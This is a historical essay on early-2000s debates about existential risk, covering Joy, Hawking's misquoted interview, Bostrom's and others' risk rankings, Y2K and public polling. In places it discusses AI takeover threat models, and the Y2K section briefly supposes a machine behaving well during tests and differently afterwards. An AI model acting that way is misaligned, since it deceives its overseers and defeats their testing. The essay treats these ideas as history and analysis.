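| Bill Joy | Unix and Sun Microsystems | Wanted people to give up the most dangerous research |
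| Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology | Wanted to move quickly, before others with worse intentions did |
| John Holland | Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution | Thought that researchers still needed a breakthrough in understanding |
| John Koza | Genetic programming, a related method | Thought that the computing needed was a huge obstacle |
| Kevin Kelly | Editing *Wired* | Expected machines to take up new roles beside people |
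| Frank Drake | The search for extraterrestrial intelligence | Spoke mainly about that search |

Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel with people who already accepted that a machine could have something like a mind, because he didn't want to spend the day on whether one could be conscious. Searle, or anyone else who thought that real intelligence needed a living brain, would have been out of place. Holland and Koza doubted that intelligent machines would arrive soon, but nobody on stage argued that they would never arrive. The panel's views are therefore little evidence of what scientists in general believed.

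Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without producing a working power station because, he thought, the theory wasn't good enough. Koza estimated that evolving a program to match one second of brain activity would take around a million billion operations, or months on an ordinary computer. Kurzweil replied that the program would have to be evolved only once, because engineers could then copy it. That was a good answer to Koza, but it didn't address Holland's doubt that anyone knew what to build.

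Kelly disputed the idea that machines would replace humans. In his talk, printed in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species rarely push out old ones. He said they find new ways to live, which is why the world has about 2 million species, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as a change in climate. He expected intelligent machines to be as varied and as foreign to us as aliens. He also pointed out that a calculator is already better at arithmetic than anyone, and nobody feels threatened by it.

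Kelly and Moravec both reasoned from evolution but reached opposite conclusions. Their disagreement depends on whether robots and people would need the same things. A calculator needs very little and can do only one job, so it threatens no one. Moravec's robots would need unlimited land, energy and raw materials, and humans have driven many species extinct by taking these resources. Kelly's argument is reassuring only if machines stay specialised or need little, and today's language models are already far less specialised than a calculator.

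The sharpest exchanges were between Joy and Merkle. Merkle described a future in which every home had a machine that could make whatever the household wanted. He also proposed a safeguard against grey goo. Tiny machines would carry no instructions and would work only while a central transmitter sent them, so turning off the transmitter would stop the machines. This would help to prevent accidents, but a terrorist could leave the safeguard out or take over the signal. When Joy asked whether nanotechnology would mainly favour attack or defence, Merkle avoided the question.

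Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on hardware and software in case it did any harm. The audience laughed, as did the Ceptual Institute's reporter, who thought Joy looked hurt. The joke was closer to the truth than most of them may have realised, because Joy had written in *Wired* that he would be morally obliged to stop working on reliable software if he ever came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming. Within half an hour Kurzweil had conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive. Afterwards people crowded round Joy in the corridor for most of an hour.

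### The replies to Joy

In July, *Wired* printed a selection of readers' letters about Joy's essay, and the editors described the response as overwhelming in their introduction (*Rants & Raves*, 2000). In October, Dixon reported in *Our Technological Future* (2000) that Joy was giving at least one public talk a week and that people had compared his essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Dixon also listed an April Wired News story headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'", so Silicon Valley may have been less excited than the magazine's readers.

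John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought that Joy had left society out of his account. Their paper *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Both sides assumed that the technology would follow its own course, and neither future arrived. A later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), accepted that self-copying technology posed a serious challenge. But it argued that "tunnel vision" makes the threats look enormous and the possible solutions tiny, because prophets follow the technology and ignore the laws, markets and institutions that grow up around it.

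Joy's own essay contains some evidence for this. He noted that the public was uneasy about genetically modified food and seemed unwilling to accept it without labels, so people were already pushing back against one of the three technologies he warned about. But consumers can only refuse what is offered for sale, and that wouldn't stop an epidemic. Brown and Duguid's argument works well against the idea that companies will inevitably fill the world with robots, but much less well against Joy's lone attacker, who doesn't need customers.

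Sid Karin, who directed an American partnership of supercomputing centres, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but was glad he had spoken. Karin asked why Joy had picked only these three technologies when ordinary computing already raised difficult questions. Vets were implanting identity chips in pets, and Karin asked whether parents should be able to do the same to their children, and whether anyone should be able to locate everybody all the time. He thought engineers had a duty to discuss these questions and to explain the benefits of their work. Karin's examples were more immediate than Joy's, but Joy had chosen his technologies because they might end humanity, which identity chips would not do.

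The Canadian science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer was more sympathetic to Joy, at least about AI. He replied to him in *The Globe and Mail* on 16 March 2000 and mentioned the Turing police from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an agency that stops AIs from becoming too powerful. In *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, Sawyer (2015) still considered conscious AI a possible, but by no means certain, danger to humanity's existence. A reader of his blog objected that an AI would have no reason to fight us. It would already control most mines and factories, and would leave people alone as people mostly leave mice alone. Sawyer answered that this was possible, but that nobody had evidence for it. Even if the reader is right, the AI would have taken over without a war, because people would live at its discretion.

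The most hostile reply came from Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More accused Joy of being ignorant of earlier thinking about these technologies and called relinquishing them unrealistic. In a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he added that doing so would be unethical and would not help humanity survive.

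The charge of ignorance is only partly fair. Joy admitted that when he reread Drexler's book after more than ten years, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. But he named the people whose ideas he was using and did not claim to have discovered the problem. He had also already heard the complaint by the time he finished the essay. People who knew about the dangers had been telling him that his worries were nothing new and that experts had written about all of it. He asked whether any of that writing had reached the public.

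More's practical objections were stronger. If careful countries stop their research and careless ones don't, the careless ones end up with the technology and nobody else knows how to defend against it. Giving up genetic engineering would also mean giving up cures, which would certainly harm the patients who would have received them, whereas nobody knew how likely Joy's catastrophe was. Joy recognised both the promised cures and the risk of an arms race, but he did not explain how to weigh the cures against the danger or which research he would stop.

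Narrower proposals attracted more agreement. Kurzweil rejected giving up whole fields but accepted a ban on building tiny machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote an article for *The New York Times* criticising the American government for publishing the full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. They called the sequence a recipe that should have stayed secret. Kurzweil had mocked Joy's position five years earlier, but the two agreed on withholding this information. They did not propose similar restrictions for robots in the article.

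### What Hawking told *Focus*

Stephen Hawking was far more famous than Joy, and his warning was much shorter. In the late summer of 2001 the German magazine *Focus* interviewed him about his forthcoming book, *The Universe in a Nutshell*. The magazine asked him which was more likely to succeed humankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race.

Newspapers around the world reported the interview on the first weekend of September, using English translations of the German. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, also reported it, then asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001) circulated them on 14 September in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. In this version, Hawking said that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because a change to the genetic code takes about 18 years to show its effect. Computers,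 by contrast, double their speed and memory every 18 months. He warned of "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He said people therefore urgently needed direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

Computers double in power every 18 months, so in the 18 years a genetically altered baby takes to grow up, they double 12 times and become about 4,000 times as powerful. Genetic engineering is too slow to keep up, so Hawking recommended connecting computers to the brain instead.

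The press reports almost reversed this. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) opened with the claim that humans would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering if they hoped to compete. It quoted Hawking as saying that "we should follow this road" if biological systems were to remain superior to electronic ones. Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001), in the *Observer*, and Carrell's *Hawking* (2001), in the *Independent*, used the same sentence. The *Independent* announced in its headline that it was time for "GM people". The *New Zealand Herald* ran Rees's version, *A tweak of the genes to conquer the computers*. The technology site IT World Canada led with computers taking over the Earth.

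| Version | How fast computers double | How slow genetic engineering is | Connecting brains to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking's English, in Angelica | Every 18 months | About 18 years to see an effect | Urgent, and his main advice |
| AP | Every 18 months | A long process | Included, after genetic engineering |
| *Observer* (Walsh) | Every month | A long road | Included, near the end |
| *Independent* (Carrell) | Every 18 months | A long process | Presented as an alternative |
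| *New Zealand Herald* (Rees) | Every 18 months | A long road | Included, after genetic engineering |
| IT World Canada | Every 18 months | About 18 years | Included |

The sentence about following this road is not in the English that Hawking supplied. Several outlets printed it in nearly identical words, so it probably came from *Focus* rather than from a careless reporter in London. The magazine may have added it while editing or translating, or Hawking may have said something like it elsewhere in the interview. Either way, the sentence turned a prediction that people would be able to alter their genes into a recommendation that they do so.

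The *Observer* also wrongly reported that computers double their performance every month. At that rate, performance would increase about 4,000-fold in a year, which is as much as Hawking expected in 18 years. A reader who knew anything about computers could have spotted the error, since a machine bought in January would have been obsolete by December.

Most of these reports did mention brain connections, but many readers may not have read that far, and some shorter versions left them out. LabOnline's *Hawking argues to alter human genes* (2001) followed the *Observer*'s wording closely but omitted the mention of brain connections between altering genes and scientists' excitement. Hinduism Today (2001) condensed the AP story into a paragraph about genetic engineering and the danger from computers.

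Editors had an obvious reason to lead with genetics, because genetic modification was one of the big arguments of the year. Scientists had published the first drafts of the human genome in February, and an Italian doctor was promising to clone a human being. The *Observer* filed the article under the ethics of genetics and asked the policy research group Genewatch for a response. Its director, Sue Mayer, said it was naive to think genetic engineering would keep people ahead of computers. Hawking made much the same point in his own English wording.

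The film references also came from the journalists. Hawking mentioned no films, but the *New Zealand Herald* began by saying that he had raised the spectre of a "Terminator-style future". It later described *Terminator* as a film about machines determined to destroy imperfections, which is not Skynet's aim in any of the films. IT World Canada cited *2001: A Space Odyssey* instead and wondered whether household appliances might rise up next. Joy's warning had been treated similarly. He had compared his fears to the Borg, the part-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and Dixon's article about him carried the headline "Star Trek or Terminator?" These reporters used the films as shorthand, expecting readers to know them. That is good evidence that *Terminator* was familiar, but it doesn't show whether anyone found Hawking's warning more frightening because of it.

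Angelica sent out the correction three days after the attacks of 11 September, when newspapers were busy with other news, so it had little chance of reaching as many readers as the original story. On the mailing list that received it, Molloy (2001) replied the same day that increasing human intelligence would also increase the kind of intelligence that had planned the attacks. This reply applied Joy's worry about dangerous individuals to Hawking's remedy.

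In October the *Daily Telegraph* asked Hawking about genetics and AI again. Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, suggested to him that Hawking didn't approve of genetically modified humans but thought them inevitable and necessary. Hawking repeated, almost word for word, the answer that Angelica had published. He wrote slowly, choosing words on a screen, so it made sense to reuse a good answer. He was still using parts of it in 2014, when the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* quoted him.

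### Would a link to the brain help?

In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, written on 5 September, Kurzweil (2001) answered the press version of Hawking's remarks before he saw the original. He called the plan to keep up with AI through genetic engineering unrealistic, arguing that machines would pass human intelligence before the first altered children grew up. Altering adults' genes would not help much either, he argued, because any brain built from DNA would still send its signals about 100 million times more slowly than electronic circuits. When Kurzweil read Hawking's actual words, he said they were more in line with his own thinking.

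Hawking and Kurzweil still disagreed about whether to fear intelligent machines. Hawking wanted brains connected to computers to prevent a takeover. Kurzweil saw the machines as the next step of a civilisation that humans had started, and thought people could shape them to reflect human values if they could agree on those values. To make the connection, he proposed sending tiny robots into the brain to communicate wirelessly with its cells, which would avoid surgery and reach many places at once.

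But Kurzweil also gave the best reason to doubt Hawking's remedy. He expected that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades, and he cited Moravec's view that a combined brain would end up more than 99.999% machine. Suppose a person connects to a computer as powerful as their brain, and the computer then doubles in power every 18 months. After 25 years, the biological part supplies about one part in 100,000 of the total power. It might still set the goals, as a lorry driver decides where to go without supplying the horsepower. But neither Hawking nor Kurzweil gave a reason to expect the weaker part to stay in charge.

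Hawking also did not explain how a computer would develop intelligence by getting faster, or why it would then oppose people. Doubling its speed makes it faster at what it already does, and Lanier and Hanson had already pressed the forecasters on this point. Hawking was answering a magazine's question in a few sentences, so a full theory would be too much to expect, but newspapers presented his answer as a scientist's finding when it was closer to an informed guess by a physicist who did not work on AI.

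Hawking worried more about engineered viruses than about AI that autumn. In October, Mail & Guardian's *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (2001) reported that he had told the *Daily Telegraph* he was "more worried about biology" in the long term. Nuclear weapons need large facilities, he said, but somebody could engineer a deadly virus in a small laboratory, by accident or on purpose. Joy had made the same argument in *Wired* eighteen months earlier. Hawking proposed settling in space, a solution Joy had rejected because most people would have to stay behind.

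## How did machines rank among the ways humanity might end?

Hawking was not unusual in worrying more about viruses than computers. Between 1996 and 2004, four authors compared the dangers that might end humanity or wreck civilisation. Only Nick Bostrom gave machines a definite rank, placing them fourth. The other three were the philosopher John Leslie, who had told Smith that being replaced by unconscious machines would be a disaster; Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal; and Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law.

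| Survey | Overall probability | What it is a probability of | How the author reached it | Place of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, *The End of the World* (1996) | About 30% | Human extinction within 500 years | A guess, adjusted by an argument about population | One of 23 numbered dangers, not ranked |
| Bostrom, "Existential Risks" (2002) | At least 25% | An existential disaster, with no time limit | Personal judgement after reviewing each danger | Fourth of 11 causes of sudden extinction |
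| Rees, *Our Final Century* (2003) | About 50% | A setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, within a century | Personal judgement | Marginal |
| Posner, *Catastrophe* (2004) | None | Not applicable | Separate estimates for some dangers | Set aside as decades away |

These percentages measure different things. Leslie's 30% is the risk that everybody dies, and it works out at about 7% a century if the risk stays constant. Rees's 50% is for a single century, but he expected survivors. He told Vision magazine in *Our Fragile Future*, "I think it is unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out." The sentence from his book that Tickell quotes in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* gives the odds that "our present civilisation" will last to the end of the century. His publishers used stronger wording. The subtitle of *Our Final Century* was "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival",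 and the blurb for the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), gave humanity itself an even chance.

Bostrom's figure covers more than extinction, because *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) also counts permanent damage to humanity's prospects as existential. A world government that permanently stopped technological progress would count, even if everyone under it lived comfortably and many people would not mind the outcome. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain in *Endgame Philosophy* that the definition sets the bar too high, because it puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category if humanity can recover.

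### How Leslie got from 5% to 40%

In an essay published just before his book, Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40%, a little higher than in the book. He had started at 5%, which he called a "guesstimate" based on dangers such as nuclear war, disease and the loss of the ozone layer. He then applied the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the 1980s:

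1. The population has grown so fast that roughly one in ten of all the people ever born is alive now.
2. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today will have lived at an ordinary time in human history.
3. If humanity lasts for many more centuries, or settles the galaxy, perhaps only one person in 10,000 will have lived when we do.
4. A hypothesis gains weight when it makes what we observe less surprising.
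5. So early extinction is more likely than the dangers alone would suggest.

Taken at face value, the argument implies a much higher risk of early extinction than Leslie claimed. One in ten is 1,000 times one in 10,000, so the odds of early extinction should rise 1,000-fold. That would turn a 5% risk, or odds of 1 to 19, into a 98% risk. Raising it to Leslie's 40% takes only about a 13-fold increase in the odds. He did think the argument lost force if the future was not yet settled, but that is no reason to choose a multiplier of 13 rather than 3 or 300. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that its conditions did not hold in our case.

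The engineer Ronald Bracewell made a more practical complaint in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie had declined to combine his separate risks mathematically because the total could not exceed 100%. But actuaries routinely combine risks of death. Ten independent dangers of 5% each give a combined risk of 40%, and thirty give 79%, so the total never reaches 100%. However, actuaries start from death records, and nobody could supply the individual probabilities for most of Leslie's dangers.

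### Where machines came in the lists

Leslie's book lists "disasters connected with computers" between nanotechnology and the failure of some other crucial technology. His essay treated full-sized computers as a nearer threat than grey goo, which he thought was probably two or three centuries away. He mentioned computers' control of nuclear weapons and of information systems that might break down, and researchers who wanted computers to replace everyone. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) still listed that replacement, but Leslie thought humans might well have a good chance of lasting five centuries.

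Bostrom ranked the causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, and offered the order as a basis for discussion:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation that we are living in without knowing it
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
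8. A physics disaster
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

In Bostrom's example for the fourth entry, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In a footnote, he called the chance of extermination in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability "extremely small", and cited Warwick as someone who took that idea seriously. Bostrom therefore ranked machines near the top while all but ruling out the robot war that most people had seen at the cinema. He also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because it might help defend against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

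Rees gave machines much less attention. In an essay to launch his book, he feared engineered viruses and a lone fanatic with "the mindset of those who design computer viruses". Computers appear there as a weapon for people to use, much as in Joy's argument about small groups. In *Apocalypse Now*, Grayling summed up the book's threats as nuclear, biological and environmental.

Richard Posner took robots seriously as a threat but left them out of his analysis. MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* quotes him as expecting robots of more than human intelligence in "decades, not centuries". He warned that people might become the chimpanzees of the twenty-first century, and that a robot would not need to be conscious to be destructive. Mises Daily quotes his warning that robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". But according to Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, Posner set superintelligent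 machines aside because they needed decades of scientific progress, and analysed asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism instead. That is a poor reason, since one of the climate estimates he used ran to 2105. An early reader, Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, was disappointed that Posner had given AI so little attention.

### "What a way to go"

The science journalist Kate Ravilious asked ten specialists to describe one danger each for "What a way to go", a feature published in *The Guardian* on 14 April 2005. The paper followed each contribution with a rough chance of the danger occurring in the next 70 years and a danger score from 1 (barely any effect on people's lives) to 10 (extinction).

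| Danger | Contributor | Chance in 70 years | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Nick Brooks | High | 6 |
| Telomere erosion, in which the protective ends of human chromosomes shorten over generations | Reinhard Stindl | Low | 8 |
| Viral pandemic | Maria Zambon | Very high | 3 |
| Terrorism | Paul Wilkinson | Very high | 2 |
| Nuclear war | Lord Garden | Low | 8 |
| Meteorite impact | Donald Yeomans | Medium | 5 |
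| Robots taking over | Hans Moravec | High | 8 |
| Cosmic rays from an exploding star | Nir Shaviv | Low | 4 |
| Super-volcanoes | Bill McGuire | Very high | 7 |
| Earth swallowed by a black hole | Richard Wilson | Exceedingly low | 10 |

By these scores, robots were arguably the worst danger in the paper. They scored at least 8 and had a chance of "high" or above, while no other danger that scored 8 or more had a chance above "low".

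However, Moravec described a mostly friendly future under the heading "Robots taking over". The robots he had long expected by mid-century would share our values, look after us at home and diagnose our illnesses, and people might become immortal by moving their minds into them. Nothing in this explains a score of 8. The "high" chance was also for super-intelligent robots existing, not for their taking over. The heading better suits Moravec's earlier predictions, since he had told *Wired* ten years before that robots would eventually want the planet's matter for themselves.

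The paper's ratings of how likely each disaster was are also unreliable. McGuire wrote that a super-eruption happens about every 50,000 years, which makes the chance in 70 years about 0.14%. The paper called this "very high", the same rating it gave a flu pandemic, although there were three flu pandemics in the twentieth century. According to Parson, an asteroid one to two kilometres wide strikes once every 100,000 to one million years, which makes the chance in 70 years at most 0.07%. The paper rated the chance of a large impact "medium".

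People who studied natural disasters sometimes resented the attention robots got. Prospect's *Catastrophe watch* (2005) opened with a London of 2030 frozen by a super-eruption in America. A writer on OUPblog complained that people behaved as if only "the march of the robots" and other man-made horrors lay ahead. The writer argued that those threats shouldn't materialise because we can prevent them. Humanity as a whole can, but no single company or government can do so alone, which was Vinge's point about competition.

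### The rival dangers and their films

Many disaster films of the period involved no hostile machines. *Armageddon* (1998) and *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) each earned about $550 million worldwide, well ahead of *Terminator 3*.

Asteroids are the easiest of these dangers to estimate, because astronomers can track them and count old craters. Parson estimates that a 10-kilometre asteroid, which would kill most or all people, strikes every 50 to 100 million years. Averaged over time, impacts of all sizes cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of them from the rarest events. In *Armageddon*, oil drillers plant a nuclear bomb inside an asteroid the size of Texas, about a million times the volume of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. *Deep Impact*, released the same year, uses a comet of a more believable size.

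Engineered disease worried all four authors. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had altered a mousepox virus to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally produced one that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Parson describes the ideal weapon as a germ that spreads through the air, kills most of its victims and has a long incubation period during which they infect others. The virus in *28 Days Later* (2002) instead spreads through blood and saliva and turns people into raging attackers within seconds, so nobody could carry it unnoticed onto a plane. Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* (2003), in which a scientist hides a virus in a popular pill, is much closer to what the authors feared.

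People had feared nuclear war the longest. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. Bostrom was not sure that such a war would kill everyone, but he ranked it second because nobody could rule that out. By 2003 Rees thought an exchange of tens of thousands of weapons had become less likely, and the use of a few in a regional conflict more likely. Hollywood's nuclear attacks had become smaller too, as in *The Sum of All Fears* (2002), where terrorists explode one bomb in Baltimore and the heroes prevent a wider war.

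Leslie, Bostrom and Posner disagreed about climate change. Scientists at the time projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. Leslie feared that warming would release methane, which would cause more warming. Bostrom ranked runaway warming last and hoped that technology would stop it. Posner thought gradual warming was not severe enough to justify the cost of preventing it, but worried about sudden changes such as a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that keep western Europe mild. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, that shutdown brings on a new ice age in only about a week.

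Bostrom thought grey goo was less likely to be an accident than a weapon. He listed several ways careful engineers could prevent an accident, such as making tiny machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. He ranked deliberate misuse first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than a defence against it. In 2004, Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, who had coined the term "grey goo", argued that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming replicators. By then, Crichton's *Prey* had appeared, and newspapers had reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

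### The collider that might destroy the Earth

One scare concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York that smashes atomic nuclei together. Before it started up in 2000, critics asked whether it might create a strangelet, a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, both of which physicists thought highly unlikely, one could absorb nuclei and grow until it turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Parson compares this to ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), a form of ice that freezes all the water it touches.

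Physicists answered that the Moon had survived similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, for billions of years. They used its survival to calculate upper limits on the annual risk. For a population of 6 billion, the maximum number of expected deaths varies widely depending on which limit is used.

| Upper limit on the annual risk | Source of the limit | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
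| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 120,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, main case | 12,000 |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN, the European laboratory | 12 |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, most favourable assumptions | About one every 80 years |

An upper limit shows how high a risk could be, but the actual risk may be much lower. For example, ten years of driving without an accident can't rule out a risk of one in twenty a year, but it doesn't mean the risk is that high. According to Reason, Posner told an audience in 2005 that the laboratory's scientists had at first estimated the chance at 1 in 500,000, but that figure was an upper limit. The collider has now run for many years without producing a strangelet.

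In 1996, Leslie had doubted that cosmic rays showed collider experiments to be safe, because any lumps the rays made in the upper atmosphere might decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow. The Moon was a better test than the Earth because it has no such atmosphere. Its survival is strong evidence of safety, but cosmic rays striking the Moon don't exactly reproduce a collider experiment. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target and sends the debris flying, while two beams meeting head-on can leave debris almost at rest, where it would have more time to do harm.

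### What films do to a sense of risk

In nearly all of these films somebody survives. Bostrom thought this distorted people's judgement, an effect he called "good-story bias". People who learn about the future from films will find robot wars and alien invasions plausible because they are familiar. A sudden extinction without heroes will seem far-fetched because films don't show it, as nobody would pay to watch. He suggested correcting for this by giving more weight to boring disasters. His calculating machine would be one of these, since it would defeat humanity before anyone could fight back.

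In WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), Posner warned that disasters in science fiction are often averted, which lulls audiences into underrating real catastrophes of every kind. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reviewing Posner's book in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology), noted that disaster films give people vivid pictures of these events, but that people struggle with the probabilities. Neither offered an experiment on film audiences, so these were hypotheses.

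### The millennium bug

Governments told people to prepare for one computer disaster, the failure of older programs in the year 2000. When Leslie's book came out in paperback in 1998, a reviewer in the London Review of Books took care to distinguish it from anxiety about that date. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 such a program worked out the age of someone born in 1940 by subtracting 40 from 99, and got 59. In 2000 it would subtract 40 from 0 and get minus 40. Nobody knew how many power stations, banks and hospitals relied on such calculations.

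Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. American officials advised households to store a few days' food and water, as they would for a winter storm. Russian and American officers spent New Year's Eve 1999 at a base in Colorado, watching missile-warning data together in case a faulty computer falsely showed an attack.

Little went wrong. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. Some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, had no serious trouble either, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But they also benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected.

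The Y2K bug had very little in common with a machine takeover. It had a known cause and a fixed date, and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. The faulty programs also had no goal that a repair would frustrate. A machine with the goal of keeping control might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, and nobody could know in advance when its behavior would change. The bug did show how much people already depended on systems they could not fully list, much as Michie had feared.

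### Are the numbers worth anything?

Fischhoff raised the main objection to Posner, asking how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. In a passage quoted by the Center for Effective Government, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling went further and accused Posner of clinging to methods that his own book had undermined.

In Parson's account, Posner valued the collider's scientific benefits at $250 million a year, which made it worth $400 million more than it cost. He then set the loss of humanity at $600 trillion and the annual risk of that loss at 1 in 10 million. Over ten years, this risk subtracts about $500 million from the collider's value, so it should not run. With CERN's upper limit for the risk, only $10 million is subtracted, and the collider should run. Posner also suspected that the benefits might be close to zero, in which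 case the risk would not change the decision.

Posner's method worked better for asteroids. He divided what governments spent each year on a danger by what the disaster would cost, which gives the annual probability at which the spending would roughly make sense. Governments spent about $4 million a year on asteroids, and he put the cost of a two-kilometre asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, so the spending suited a risk of about 1 in 750 million. Parson gives Posner's estimate of the actual risk as 1 in 250,000, which is 3,000 times higher, so even a tenfold error in either direction would leave the spending too low. But according to Reason, Posner said in a 2005 talk that the odds of a strike with the same death toll were between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million, which would shrink the gap to between 8 and 15 times.

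Bostrom defended rough estimates on different grounds, arguing that people have to act on what they know at the time and that refusing to name a number doesn't remove the risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they were right to treat it as a risk until they had established that. He added that even a 1% chance of an existential disaster would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake.

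This is a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make 25% a better figure than 5% or 60%. Nobody can check such a number against past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct, and Bostrom noted that betting markets can't help, since a person who bet on extinction would never collect. People who think the danger is large are also more likely to write books about it. Rees's figure is slightly easier to test, because survivors could see whether civilisation had suffered a setback, though they would have only one century to judge by.

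Machines were the hardest risk to assess by any of these methods, because there was no record of past disasters like impact craters and no natural evidence of safety like the Moon's survival. If the world had spent $1 million a year in 2004 on making future AI safe, that would have matched a risk of 1 in 600 million a year, given Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction. Such a low risk is hard to reconcile with his own expectation of superhuman robots within decades. But Parson points out that the right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk, and is zero if nothing can reduce it. Astronomers knew in 2004 that another telescope would find more asteroids, but nobody yet knew what would keep a superintelligence under control, so the best case for spending was to find out.

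## Was the public afraid of an AI takeover?

Few Americans seem to have been thinking about machines when pollsters asked them about the new century around 2000. They worried about terrorists, pollution, war and crime. But pollsters rarely asked about an AI takeover, so nobody knows how many people would have said they feared one. Pollsters began asking regularly only in the 2010s, and then they found considerable worry.

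### What Americans expected in 1999

The fullest record from the time is Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role*, published on 24 October 1999. Interviewers telephoned 1,546 American adults between 6 April and 6 May 1999, starting six days after *The Matrix* opened in American cinemas. Of those interviewed, 81% were optimistic about the next fifty years for themselves and their families, and 70% were optimistic about the country. The share who said science and technology would play a major role in making life better was 89%, up from 77% in 1996.

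People were less united about relying on technology. While 55% thought it was good because it makes life easier, 39% thought it was bad "because we will become too dependent on it and life will get too complicated". The second answer is close to what Michie and Warwick feared, but it combines two complaints. People could have chosen it because they couldn't program a video recorder or because they expected to lose control of the power grid.

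In a second survey in September 1999, only 16% described themselves as worried about the coming of the year 2000, down from 25% in the spring. In the spring survey, interviewers asked the 394 worried people to explain why in their own words. The Y2K bug came up in 43% of the answers, war or Armageddon in 17%, and technology growing too fast or running our lives in just 3%. That 3% was about 12 of the 1,546 people surveyed, and their answers were the closest in the published results to naming a takeover.

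Interviewers also read out possible threats to the country's future. Sixty-six percent of people called environmental problems a major threat, 64% said this of international terrorists and 52% of population growth. The share for the pace of technological change was 35%, level with multinational corporations and just ahead of the news media. The share for technological change had risen from 29% in 1996, and it was much higher among African Americans (53%) than among whites (about a third). Interviewers didn't ask what people had in mind, which could have been cloning, the internet or their jobs.

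The table shows how many people thought each event in the survey would definitely or probably happen within fifty years.

| Event | Share expecting it |
|---|---|
| A terrorist attack on the United States with biological or chemical weapons | 64% |
| A major world energy crisis | 63% |
| An epidemic worse than AIDS | 56% |
| Human cloning | 51% |
| The return of Jesus Christ | 44% |
| A nuclear war | 41% |
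| An asteroid hitting the Earth | 31% |
| Contact with alien life | 27% |
| Machines taking over | No question |

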